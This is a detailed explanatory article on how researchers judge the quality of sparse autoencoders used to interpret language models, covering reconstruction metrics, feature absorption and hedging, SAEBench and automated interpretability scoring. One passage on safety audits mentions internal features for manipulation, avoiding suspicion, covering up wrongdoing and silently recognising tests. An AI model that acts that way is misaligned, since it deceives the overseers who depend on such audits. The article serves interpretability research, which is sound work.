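# Judging the quality of sparse autoencoders in language models, and why no general framework for it exists yet

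## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its quality could mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one property that a person can recognise, such as a text being in French or a piece of code having a security hole. If so, a researcher could read off what the model represents at a given point in a text, which is not apparent from the raw numbers in its internal state. SAEs are a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside a model as well as its outputs.

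Anyone who trains or downloads an SAE needs a way to tell whether it is good. Researchers have not agreed on one, because of what an SAE is supposed to find.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, the residual stream is a running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. For example, after layer 12, the residual stream at a token is the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of layers 1 to 12. Most SAEs learn from the residual stream. It has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that much SAE research uses.

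The individual units of a network often respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time explains little. SAEs rest on two hypotheses about where the meaning lies instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature (a property that the model itself represents) corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations, and an activation vector $x$ is roughly a sum of such directions:

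$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength on this token, which is zero for most features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions of this kind are the best account of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. The weak version has decent support, because simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations, and adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. The survey also lists representations that don't fit the strong version because they spread over several interacting dimensions or depend on nonlinear transformations. It treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

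The superposition hypothesis adds that a model has many more features, $m$, than its activation vector has dimensions, $d$ ($m \gg d$). A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles, and features along these directions interfere little with one another as long as few are active at once. Each unit would then take part in many features, which would explain why single units respond to unrelated things. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has established superposition in large language models. Units that respond to unrelated things can arise without it, and methods like SAEs can find readable directions even where it is absent, so a readable SAE is weak evidence for the hypothesis that motivated it.

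Many papers use "feature" both for the property in the model and for the SAE unit that may or may not capture it. The unit is also called a latent. Using separate words helps because much of the argument about SAEs is about whether latents match features at all.

### Encoder, decoder and training objective

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

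$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry $z_j$ belongs to one latent. The latent's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ and its entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$ determine when it fires. When it fires, it adds $z_j d_j$ to the reconstruction, where $d_j$ is its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, called the decoder direction. Apart from the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, the reconstruction is $\sum_j z_j d_j$, which has the same form as the sum of features above, with learned directions in place of the true ones. The decoder directions together are the dictionary, and their number is the SAE's width.

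In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of a typical size on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, 32 for each of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions. In one setting, an average of 160 latents are active on a token, or about 0.2% of the dictionary. The SAE represents the activation's 2,304 numbers with about 160 non-zero numbers and a record of which latents they belong to. Its two matrices hold about 340 million weights in total, and training one SAE on 500 million tokens took about twelve hours on a single graphics processor.

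Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of a squared error and a sparsity penalty, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The squared error falls as the reconstruction gets closer to the activation. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the designer will give up for sparsity. The designer wants a low L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but L0 changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the penalty uses the sum of absolute values instead. The SAE could lower this penalty without becoming sparser by making its activations tiny and its decoder directions very long. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. The penalty still reduces activations even where a feature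 is plainly present, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

Several architectures deal with sparsity in other ways. Five names recur in the literature:

- ReLU SAEs, the original design, set negative encoder outputs to zero and rely on the penalty above for the rest.
- TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each token.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the $Bk$ largest outputs across a batch of $B$ tokens, so that some tokens can use more latents than others.
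- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set any output below it to zero.
- Matryoshka SAEs change the loss: they train nested dictionaries, in which the first latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones.

### Uses in late 2026

AI developers now use SAEs in safety checks on new models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes experiments with SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a chapter on the model's internals, with sections on destructive actions, covering up wrongdoing, and signs that the model recognises a test without mentioning it. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of that card, places the SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model and lists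 labels of its latents, among them "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". An auditor who acts on such a label is relying on the quality of the SAE behind it. Google has released Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as an open suite of SAEs and related tools for all Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an alternative to SAEs that trains Claude to explain its own activations in words.

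### The missing answer key

People can easily grade a spam filter by labeling a set of messages and counting the filter's mistakes, but no such answer key exists for an SAE. Nothing in training specifies what a latent should stand for, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the 73,728 decoder directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) wrote in *SAEBench*, the post that launched the best-known public test suite for SAEs, that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

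Researchers fall back on proxies, quantities they can compute and expect to rise with quality. Which proxy makes sense depends on what "quality" means, and researchers mean at least three things by it.

One meaning of quality is recovery, which is how well an SAE finds the features that the model itself uses. Korznikov and colleagues call it a fundamental premise of SAEs that training for reconstruction and sparsity will yield decoder directions that align with the true $f_j$. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, defines quality almost identically, as the degree to which latent directions align with "semantically meaningful features". But Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a model uses and people have no word for, and an SAE that recovered those would do well by the first definition but might look poor by the second. Recovery is also the most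 demanding meaning. An auditor needs it to conclude that a model has no feature for deception, because an incomplete dictionary could lack a latent for a feature that the model has. Researchers dispute whether a unique set of features exists to recover.

Usefulness is easier to observe, because one can see whether a task succeeded without knowing the true features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAEBench*, the full paper on the suite, for judging SAEs by properties that practitioners care about. Their earlier post recommended performance on downstream tasks, meaning jobs that someone wants done with the SAE, as a robust signal. However, a judgment based on one task applies only to that task. The post reports that the best SAE varies from one task to another, which is why the team chose not to merge their scores into a single number. Usefulness also depends on the alternatives,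 and simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the suite's own tasks.

In the remaining sense, a good SAE gives a short and faithful description of the activations, with no claim about what is really in the model. Barez and colleagues trace this aim to sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers looked for a dictionary $D$ and codes $z$ such that $x \approx Dz$ with few non-zero entries in $z$. Designers of new SAE architectures mostly use this standard in practice, since they report how much reconstruction improves at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues object that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing. Counting the dictionary as part of the description would rule this case out, but reconstruction and L0 do not include it.

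### One SAE, three verdicts

An example from the post by Karvonen and colleagues shows how much the verdicts can differ. Suppose a model has a feature for "starts with S", with direction $f_1$, and a feature for the word "short", with direction $f_2$. The two directions are orthogonal and have length 1. The activation is $f_1 + f_2$ on the token "short" and $f_1$ on every other token that starts with S.

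An SAE whose two decoder directions are $f_1$ and $f_2$ reconstructs everything perfectly. On "short" it uses two latents, each with activation 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. Suppose we replace the second direction with $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The new latent can by itself reconstruct "short", with activation $\sqrt{2}$, provided that the "starts with S" latent does not fire there. The encoder can ensure this by computing that latent's activation as the dot product with $f_1 - f_2$, which is 0 on "short" and 1 on the other tokens. The error is still zero, but L0 on "short" drops from 2 to 1 and the penalty drops to about $1.41\lambda$, so training will favor the second SAE.

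It is the better of the two at describing the activations, because its description is equally faithful and shorter. But it is worse at recovering the model's features, because one of its directions now lies 45 degrees away from the feature it should match. Its usefulness therefore depends on the task. One latent finds the word "short" without error, but anyone who uses the other to find words that start with S will miss "short" every time. Researchers call this fault feature absorption, and it is less regular in real SAEs than in this example. Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" latent that might fire on 95% of the right tokens and fail on an arbitrary 5%.

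### What SAEBench contains

SAEBench responds to the lack of a single ideal score by running eight metrics, which Karvonen and colleagues sort under four capabilities.

| Capability | Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How much of the model's next-token prediction survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How accurately a language model predicts where a latent fires from a written description of it |
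| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well a classifier recognises a labelled concept from only a few latents |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How often a general latent fails to fire because other latents have taken over the case |
| Feature disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one attribute, such as the country a city is in, and leaves others, such as its language, alone |
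| Feature disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal | Whether setting a few latents to zero rids a biased classifier of an unwanted cue, such as gender |
| Feature disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation | Whether setting one class's latents to zero harms the classifier for that class only |
| Feature disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge |

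The paper omits RAVEL from its list of capabilities, but the metric it describes is a test of disentanglement. Karvonen and colleagues designed the suite to run from one script in one to two hours per SAE, and released over 200 SAEs of seven architectures with it so that newcomers can compare their scores with existing ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that the suite has gained a second version of sparse probing since publication, named sae-probes. The same audit does not count feature absorption as a measure of general quality, because the metric is designed to diagnose a single fault.

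The suite covers the three meanings of quality unevenly. Loss recovered and L0 together measure whether the description is faithful and short. Unlearning and the removal of spurious correlations resemble tasks that someone might want done. No metric directly tests whether the autoencoder recovers the model's own features, since most of the other metrics start from concepts that people have named and labelled. The absorption metric comes closest. It trains an ordinary classifier to recognise a token's first letter from the model's activations, then treats the classifier's direction as the ground truth for that feature. First-letter labels are easy to obtain, but the English alphabet has only 26 letters, and under superposition Gemma-2-2B would have far more than 2,304 features in a single layer.

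## Scores for reconstruction and sparsity

The simplest scores for an SAE are L0, explained variance and loss recovered. L0 counts the active latents, and the other two measure the reconstruction. All three can be computed on ordinary text without labels or human judgment.

### How to compute them

To get L0, a researcher runs the language model on text that was not in the SAE's training data, records the activation $x$ at every token, encodes it, and averages the number of non-zero entries in $z$:

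$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert z\rVert_0$$

A TopK SAE has an L0 of $k$ by construction. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, L0 depends on how the sparsity penalty affects training, so researchers have to measure it. L0 is an average, so it doesn't show whether some latents fire on almost every token. Such latents are often hard to interpret.

Explained variance uses the same activations and compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

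$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always returns $\bar{x}$ scores 0. Some papers instead report one minus this score, called the fraction of variance unexplained, or the mean squared error (MSE). The choice of text affects the result. SAEs reconstruct tokens near the start of a passage more easily, so Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the first 200 tokens of each 1,024-token passage before measuring.

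Explained variance counts an error in any direction alike, although the model may depend heavily on some directions and barely on others. Loss recovered tests the effect on the model itself. The researcher runs the model three times on the same text: once unmodified, once with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at the SAE's layer, and once with zeros in place of $x$. Each run gives a cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. If the three losses are $H_{\text{orig}}$, $H^*$ and $H_0$, then

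$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in the unmodified model, 12.0 when the activation is replaced with zeros, and 2.2 when it is replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. Loss recovered is $(2.2-12.0)/(2.0-12.0) = 0.98$, but perplexity, the exponential of the loss, has risen from about 7.4 to about 9.0, or by 22%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so this is a noticeable loss of ability. The score is still close to 1 because the SAE's 0.2-nat increase in loss is small compared with the 10-nat increase from zeroing the activation. On the same scale, a score of 0.90 would mean a loss of 3.0 and a perplexity 2.7 times the original.

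The increase in loss, here 0.2 nats, is therefore worth reporting alongside the ratio. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which proposes a new architecture, reports both, along with squared error, L0 and the fraction of latents that are alive, meaning they fire at all. The ratio is also hard to compare across layers, since zeroing the activations raises the loss more at some layers than at others.

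### Comparing curves

An SAE that can use more latents per token will usually reconstruct better. If one SAE explains 80% of the variance with an L0 of 100 and another explains 75% with an L0 of 40, we can't tell from those numbers which design is better. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of each design at different sparsity settings, plot reconstruction against L0, and compare the curves. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200 and training baselines in a directly comparable way. Many of the other scores in SAEBench also change with L0, so an apparent improvement at one point may come only from a difference in sparsity.

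In these results, how much the architectures differ on loss recovered depends on L0. Below an L0 of 100, the differences are clear, with BatchTopK first, TopK second and ReLU last. Between 100 and 500, most architectures score about the same, and only ReLU and p-anneal, a variant with a modified sparsity penalty, score lower.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports a similar case. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, its design had a lower squared error than 47 of 51 SAEBench SAEs, tied with three and lost to one. Across squared error, added loss and loss recovered, it lost 11 of 153 comparisons, all at an L0 of 40 or less, so testing only at an L0 of 100 would have missed the weakness.

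An SAE can have a better curve without having better features. Karvonen and colleagues describe an infinitely wide lookup table that would beat every real SAE on such a plot, because its L0, explained variance and loss recovered would all be 1.

Real SAEs are far from this limit, but widening them has some of the same effect. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to about 65,000, loss recovered generally improved, but feature absorption got worse in every architecture, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Some designs also rank differently on the curve than on other tests. Gated SAEs, which use a separate part of the encoder to decide whether a latent fires, do better than p-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption. Matryoshka SAEs do better on several concept tests than their curve suggests.

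### Feature absorption

In the earlier example of the word "short", training favours absorption because it makes the SAE sparser at no cost in accuracy. A larger sample shows the size of the gain. Suppose a model also has a feature for the word "snake", and that of 1,000 tokens, 50 start with S and 5 of those are "snake". Without absorption, the "starts with S" latent and the "snake" latent both fire on "snake". With absorption, the "snake" latent supplies both directions and the "starts with S" latent stays off. Counting only these two latents gives:

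| | Active on "snake" | Active on other S words | Total over 1,000 tokens | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 2 | 1 | 55 | 0 |
| With absorption | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0 |

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to lower, but they can also benefit when the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "snake". A latent for something else in the activation can then fire in its place and reduce the reconstruction error.

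*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the fault and produced it in a toy model with four orthogonal features and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The team then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, and changed nothing else. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction for feature 1 became a mixture of the two features. The latents for the other two features stayed correct. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, so the fault is not an accident of one training run.

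They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, Google's set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In one SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the spelling information from the component that the latent had absorbed.

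Their metric turns this case study into a count:

1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to read a token's first letter from the model's activations. Then find the latents that best detect that letter. There is usually one, but some SAEs have separate latents for "l" and "L", so a further latent joins the set if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.
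2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each such token, estimate how much ablating each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter over the other 25.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

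The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with width and with sparsity. Both trends fit the mechanism. An SAE can absorb "starts with S" into a "snake" latent only if it is wide enough to have one, and activating one latent instead of two helps more when few latents can be active.

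The team set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and expects the metric to undercount because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. The metric also fails past layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it answers, so ablating latents at the original token changes little.

SAEBench uses a modified version of the absorption metric. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this version as replacing ablation with each latent's contribution along the probe direction, which can be computed at any layer. It also detects partial and shared absorption. Unlike ablation, however, projection onto a probe doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

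### Feature hedging

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but narrow SAEs have a different fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own, the reconstruction term of the objective causes it to mix correlated features into the latents it has.

The smallest example has two orthogonal features of length 1 and an SAE with one latent. Feature $f_2$ appears only together with $f_1$. The activation is $f_1$ on 30% of tokens, $f_1+f_2$ on 10%, and zero on the rest. Let the latent's encoder and decoder both point along $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, with no biases. The expected squared error is then

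$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

If the latent points exactly at $f_1$, so that $\theta = 0$, the error is 0.1, all of it from the missing $f_2$. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when $\theta$ is about 17 degrees, so training will tilt the latent away from the feature it should represent. Because $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$, the tilted latent fires no more often than the correct one, and a stronger sparsity penalty therefore does not correct the tilt.

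Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one picks up a negative component of the other. If they are positively correlated but can also appear alone, a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent the mixing, because a latent that mixed them would fire on extra tokens. In these toy models with correlated features, an SAE with a latent for every feature learned the right directions.

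To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training both the enlarged SAE and the original on the same data. If an old latent had included part of a feature that a new latent now represented, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tried.

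One case study added a single latent, which came to fire on style-sheet links in web pages. Among the existing latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links, lost the most of the new latent's direction. This is good evidence that the mixing follows real correlations in the text. But the method takes a lot of compute, because every measurement requires more training.

Widening an SAE thus reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off within a single dictionary, since their small inner dictionaries reduce absorption but show hedging because they are narrow. Changing the weight on each inner dictionary's loss can balance the two faults, although a single set of weights can't always do so for every latent.

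### An L0 that is too low or too high

Width limits how many features an SAE can hold, and L0 limits how many it can use at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that too low an L0 also causes hedging, even in an SAE with a latent for every feature. In the paper's toy model, two of the five features were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 recovered all five, but one trained with an L0 of 1.8 mixed them together, even though its training started from the correct solution.

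In a larger toy model with 50 features, an average of 11 were active at a time. At an L0 of 5, every latent in the SAE was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned wrong latents, but many remained correct, so setting L0 too low did more damage than setting it too high. The damage from a low L0 was also harder to repair. When L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training, the SAE kept many of its wrong latents, but when L0 fell from 20 to 11, the SAE recovered the features.

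These results are a serious problem for the sparsity–reconstruction curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents at the same L0. A researcher who chose by the curve would therefore discard the correct dictionary. They prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error, so gradient descent moves away from it.

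In a language model nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for it through the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of the SAE's $h$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions overlap and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. The team then trained SAEs of width 32,768 on a layer of Gemma-2-2B and a layer of Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing did best just above that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, and the paper concludes that most are too sparse.

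That conclusion is less certain than the toy results. For Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ has a long, shallow minimum, and the team recommends using it to rule out clearly wrong values rather than to pick the best one. Other evidence supports lower L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across the SAEBench scores. In their absorption study, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half.

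The idea of a single true L0 also assumes that activations are sums of separate features. Even if they are, one value may not suit every latent. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents fired too often and others too rarely. Even if no single true L0 exists, an SAE with a very low L0 and an impressive reconstruction score deserves suspicion.

### Structure in the reconstruction error

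Even a good SAE leaves an error $x-\hat{x}$. Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict this error from the activation for 329 public SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. On activations not used for the fit, the regression generally explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length and, depending on the SAE, 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself. Random noise would not be predictable, so an explained variance of 0.8 does not show that the SAE captured the meaningful part of the activation and dropped only noise. Shrinkage, the tendency of reconstructions to come out too short, accounts for only part of the effect, because the predicted error points in a noticeably different direction from the activation.

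Wider SAEs have smaller errors than narrower ones, but their errors tend to be largest on the same tokens, so an auditor who switches to a larger SAE should expect gaps in much the same places. In the middle layers examined, the part of the error that a linear map can't predict stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed L0. If that trend continues, widening alone will never bring explained variance to 1.

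The team suspects that the linearly predictable part contains features the SAE has not learned, and that the nonlinear part contains fewer of them. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, and the origin of the nonlinear part remains unclear. A weak encoder is probably not the main cause, because a better method of choosing latent activations, applied to the same decoder, barely reduced the nonlinear part.

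Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Earlier work they review found that SAE errors hurt predictions more than random errors of the same length, but the gap disappeared when later researchers used differences between real activations as the comparison. SAE errors may therefore be no more harmful than other changes of the same size, but losing the information that SAEs leave out still worsens the model's predictions.

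### Where these scores remain useful

L0 and explained variance require only the SAE and stored activations, while loss recovered requires a few extra runs of the model. These scores are also precise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tracked ten representative metrics through a training run of 1.5 billion tokens, and none separated the SAEs as clearly or as steadily as mean squared error did. The scores are therefore useful for catching a failed training run or comparing two training recipes on the same layer at the same L0.

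Reconstruction and sparsity scores are weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues report a synthetic test in which an SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged while the dictionaries from two training runs are hardly more alike than random ones.

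Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity-reconstruction curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. "Not sufficient" is well supported, but good reconstruction is necessary only when L0 is high enough. The hand-built SAE in *Sparse but Wrong* had every feature right and still reconstructed badly when its L0 was too low. Poor reconstruction at a high L0 is a good reason to reject an SAE, since its latents leave out much of what the model represents. At a very low L0, it may only mean that the SAE had too few active latents.

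## Scores for how well a latent can be explained

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even if nobody can say what its latents represent. Researchers can find out what a latent represents by reading text on which it fires, but doing this for 73,728 latents would take too long. Automated interpretability, or autointerp, uses language models to do the reading.

### The autointerp procedure

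In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use a typical version:

1. Sample 1,000 latents from those that fire at all, and record their activations on 2 million tokens of text, split into sequences of 128 tokens.
2. For each latent, pick the sequences with the highest activations, plus others drawn with a probability proportional to their activation. Mark the tokens on which the latent fires.
3. Show the marked sequences to a language model and ask it to describe the latent.
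4. Put together a test set of 14 sequences without marks: 2 with the highest activations, 2 drawn in proportion to activation, and 10 drawn at random from the rest.
5. Give the description and the shuffled test set to a second language model, the judge, and ask which sequences make the latent fire. The latent's score is the share of correct answers.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this takes about nine minutes per SAE.

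In this test, called detection, the judge only decides whether the latent fires somewhere in a sequence. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees a sequence with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on those tokens. In an older method, simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains.

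### How the set-up changes the score

The mix of sequences in the test set determines what a score means. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71 in SAEBench, because 10 of the 14 sequences are random and most latents seldom fire on random text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) used 100 sequences on which the latent fires and 100 on which it does not, so the same judge would score 0.50. The descriptions in that study scored 0.72 on average, which is well above chance on its balanced test but almost the same as the "no" judge's score in SAEBench.

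Latents are easiest to explain when they fire most strongly, but their strongest activations are only a small share of the total. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the describing model saw 40 examples, four from each of ten bands of activation strength. The paper also reports accuracy by band, which shows whether a description still holds when the latent fires weakly. Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, scored higher than SAEs in the weak bands.

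A researcher can also raise the average by leaving out difficult latents. *ScopeSAE* (2026) samples 100 latents per SAE, but only from those that pass filters for activation and number of contexts. GPT-4o then reads the contexts where each latent activates most strongly and returns a description and a score in one step. The paper checks these scores against human annotators, but it doesn't test the descriptions by using them to make predictions on new text. Because the average excludes every latent that failed the filters, an SAE with a few clear latents and many obscure ones could score well.

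A weak judge can make a latent look harder to understand than it is. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared five language models as judges on a related test, in which the judge picks the odd text out. Scores from the smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, correlated at 0.52 with human scores. The four stronger models reached 0.76 to 0.83.

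Even with a fixed set-up, autointerp scores often fail to distinguish between SAE architectures, as Karvonen and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. In their own results, the scores generally rose with width for every architecture.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a latent fires on 1 token in 10,000. Its description correctly predicts 90% of the firings, but also wrongly predicts a firing on 10% of the other tokens. On a balanced test, where the latent fires on half the tokens, the description scores 0.90.

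A million tokens of ordinary text contain 100 firings, and the description correctly predicts 90 of them. It also wrongly predicts firings on 10% of the other 999,900 tokens, or 99,990. Only 90 of its 100,080 predicted firings are real, or about 0.09%.

In general, if the latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the description has recall $r$ (the share of firings it catches) and false-alarm rate $f$, then

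$$\text{balanced score} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $r$ at 90%, it depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Balanced score | Precision in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.945 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.950 | 8% |
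| 0.01% | 0.950 | 47% |

The balanced score barely changes over the last three rows, while precision rises about fiftyfold. A test with 100 non-firing examples per latent is also too small to measure these differences, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce, on average, one error in every ten tests. Accuracy on ordinary text is no better, because a description that never predicted a firing would be right on 99.99% of tokens.

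A firing rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) focuses on a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents and an L0 of 107, so the average latent in that SAE fires on roughly 1 token in 10,000.

In practice, false positives mostly occur on text that resembles the real cases. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" got a high score because the scoring method depended mostly on recall. According to the paper, measuring precision with GPT-4's predictions takes an extremely large amount of compute. The paper instead describes latents with short token patterns, which may contain wildcards and which a program can match against a lot of text with little compute. Such patterns can capture "don't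 stop" but are unlikely to capture an abstract concept such as deception.

How much low precision matters depends on how the explanation is used. If a latent fires and its explanation is "stop", the auditor learns something true but vague. But an auditor who expects the latent to fire on a text full of the word "stop" will nearly always be wrong. The second inference is riskier in a safety check, because the auditor may take the latent's failure to fire as evidence that the model is not representing the concept.

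### Does the latent fire wherever the concept occurs?

When a latent doesn't fire where its description predicts, the fault may lie with the latent or with the description, which may be too broad or wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write better descriptions, gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. The site's description of one latent was about web development instructions, but text written to fit it never made the latent fire. For another latent, a baseline method produced the description "third-person singular verbs", although the latent fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper chose these cases to show the strengths of its own method, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

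The other possibility is that the description is right but the latent misses some cases. Tian and colleagues test for this without using a description. They collect 15 short passages on which a latent fires and have GPT-4.1 mini write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that make it fire. In early trials, adding a description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, which the team attributes to vague descriptions.

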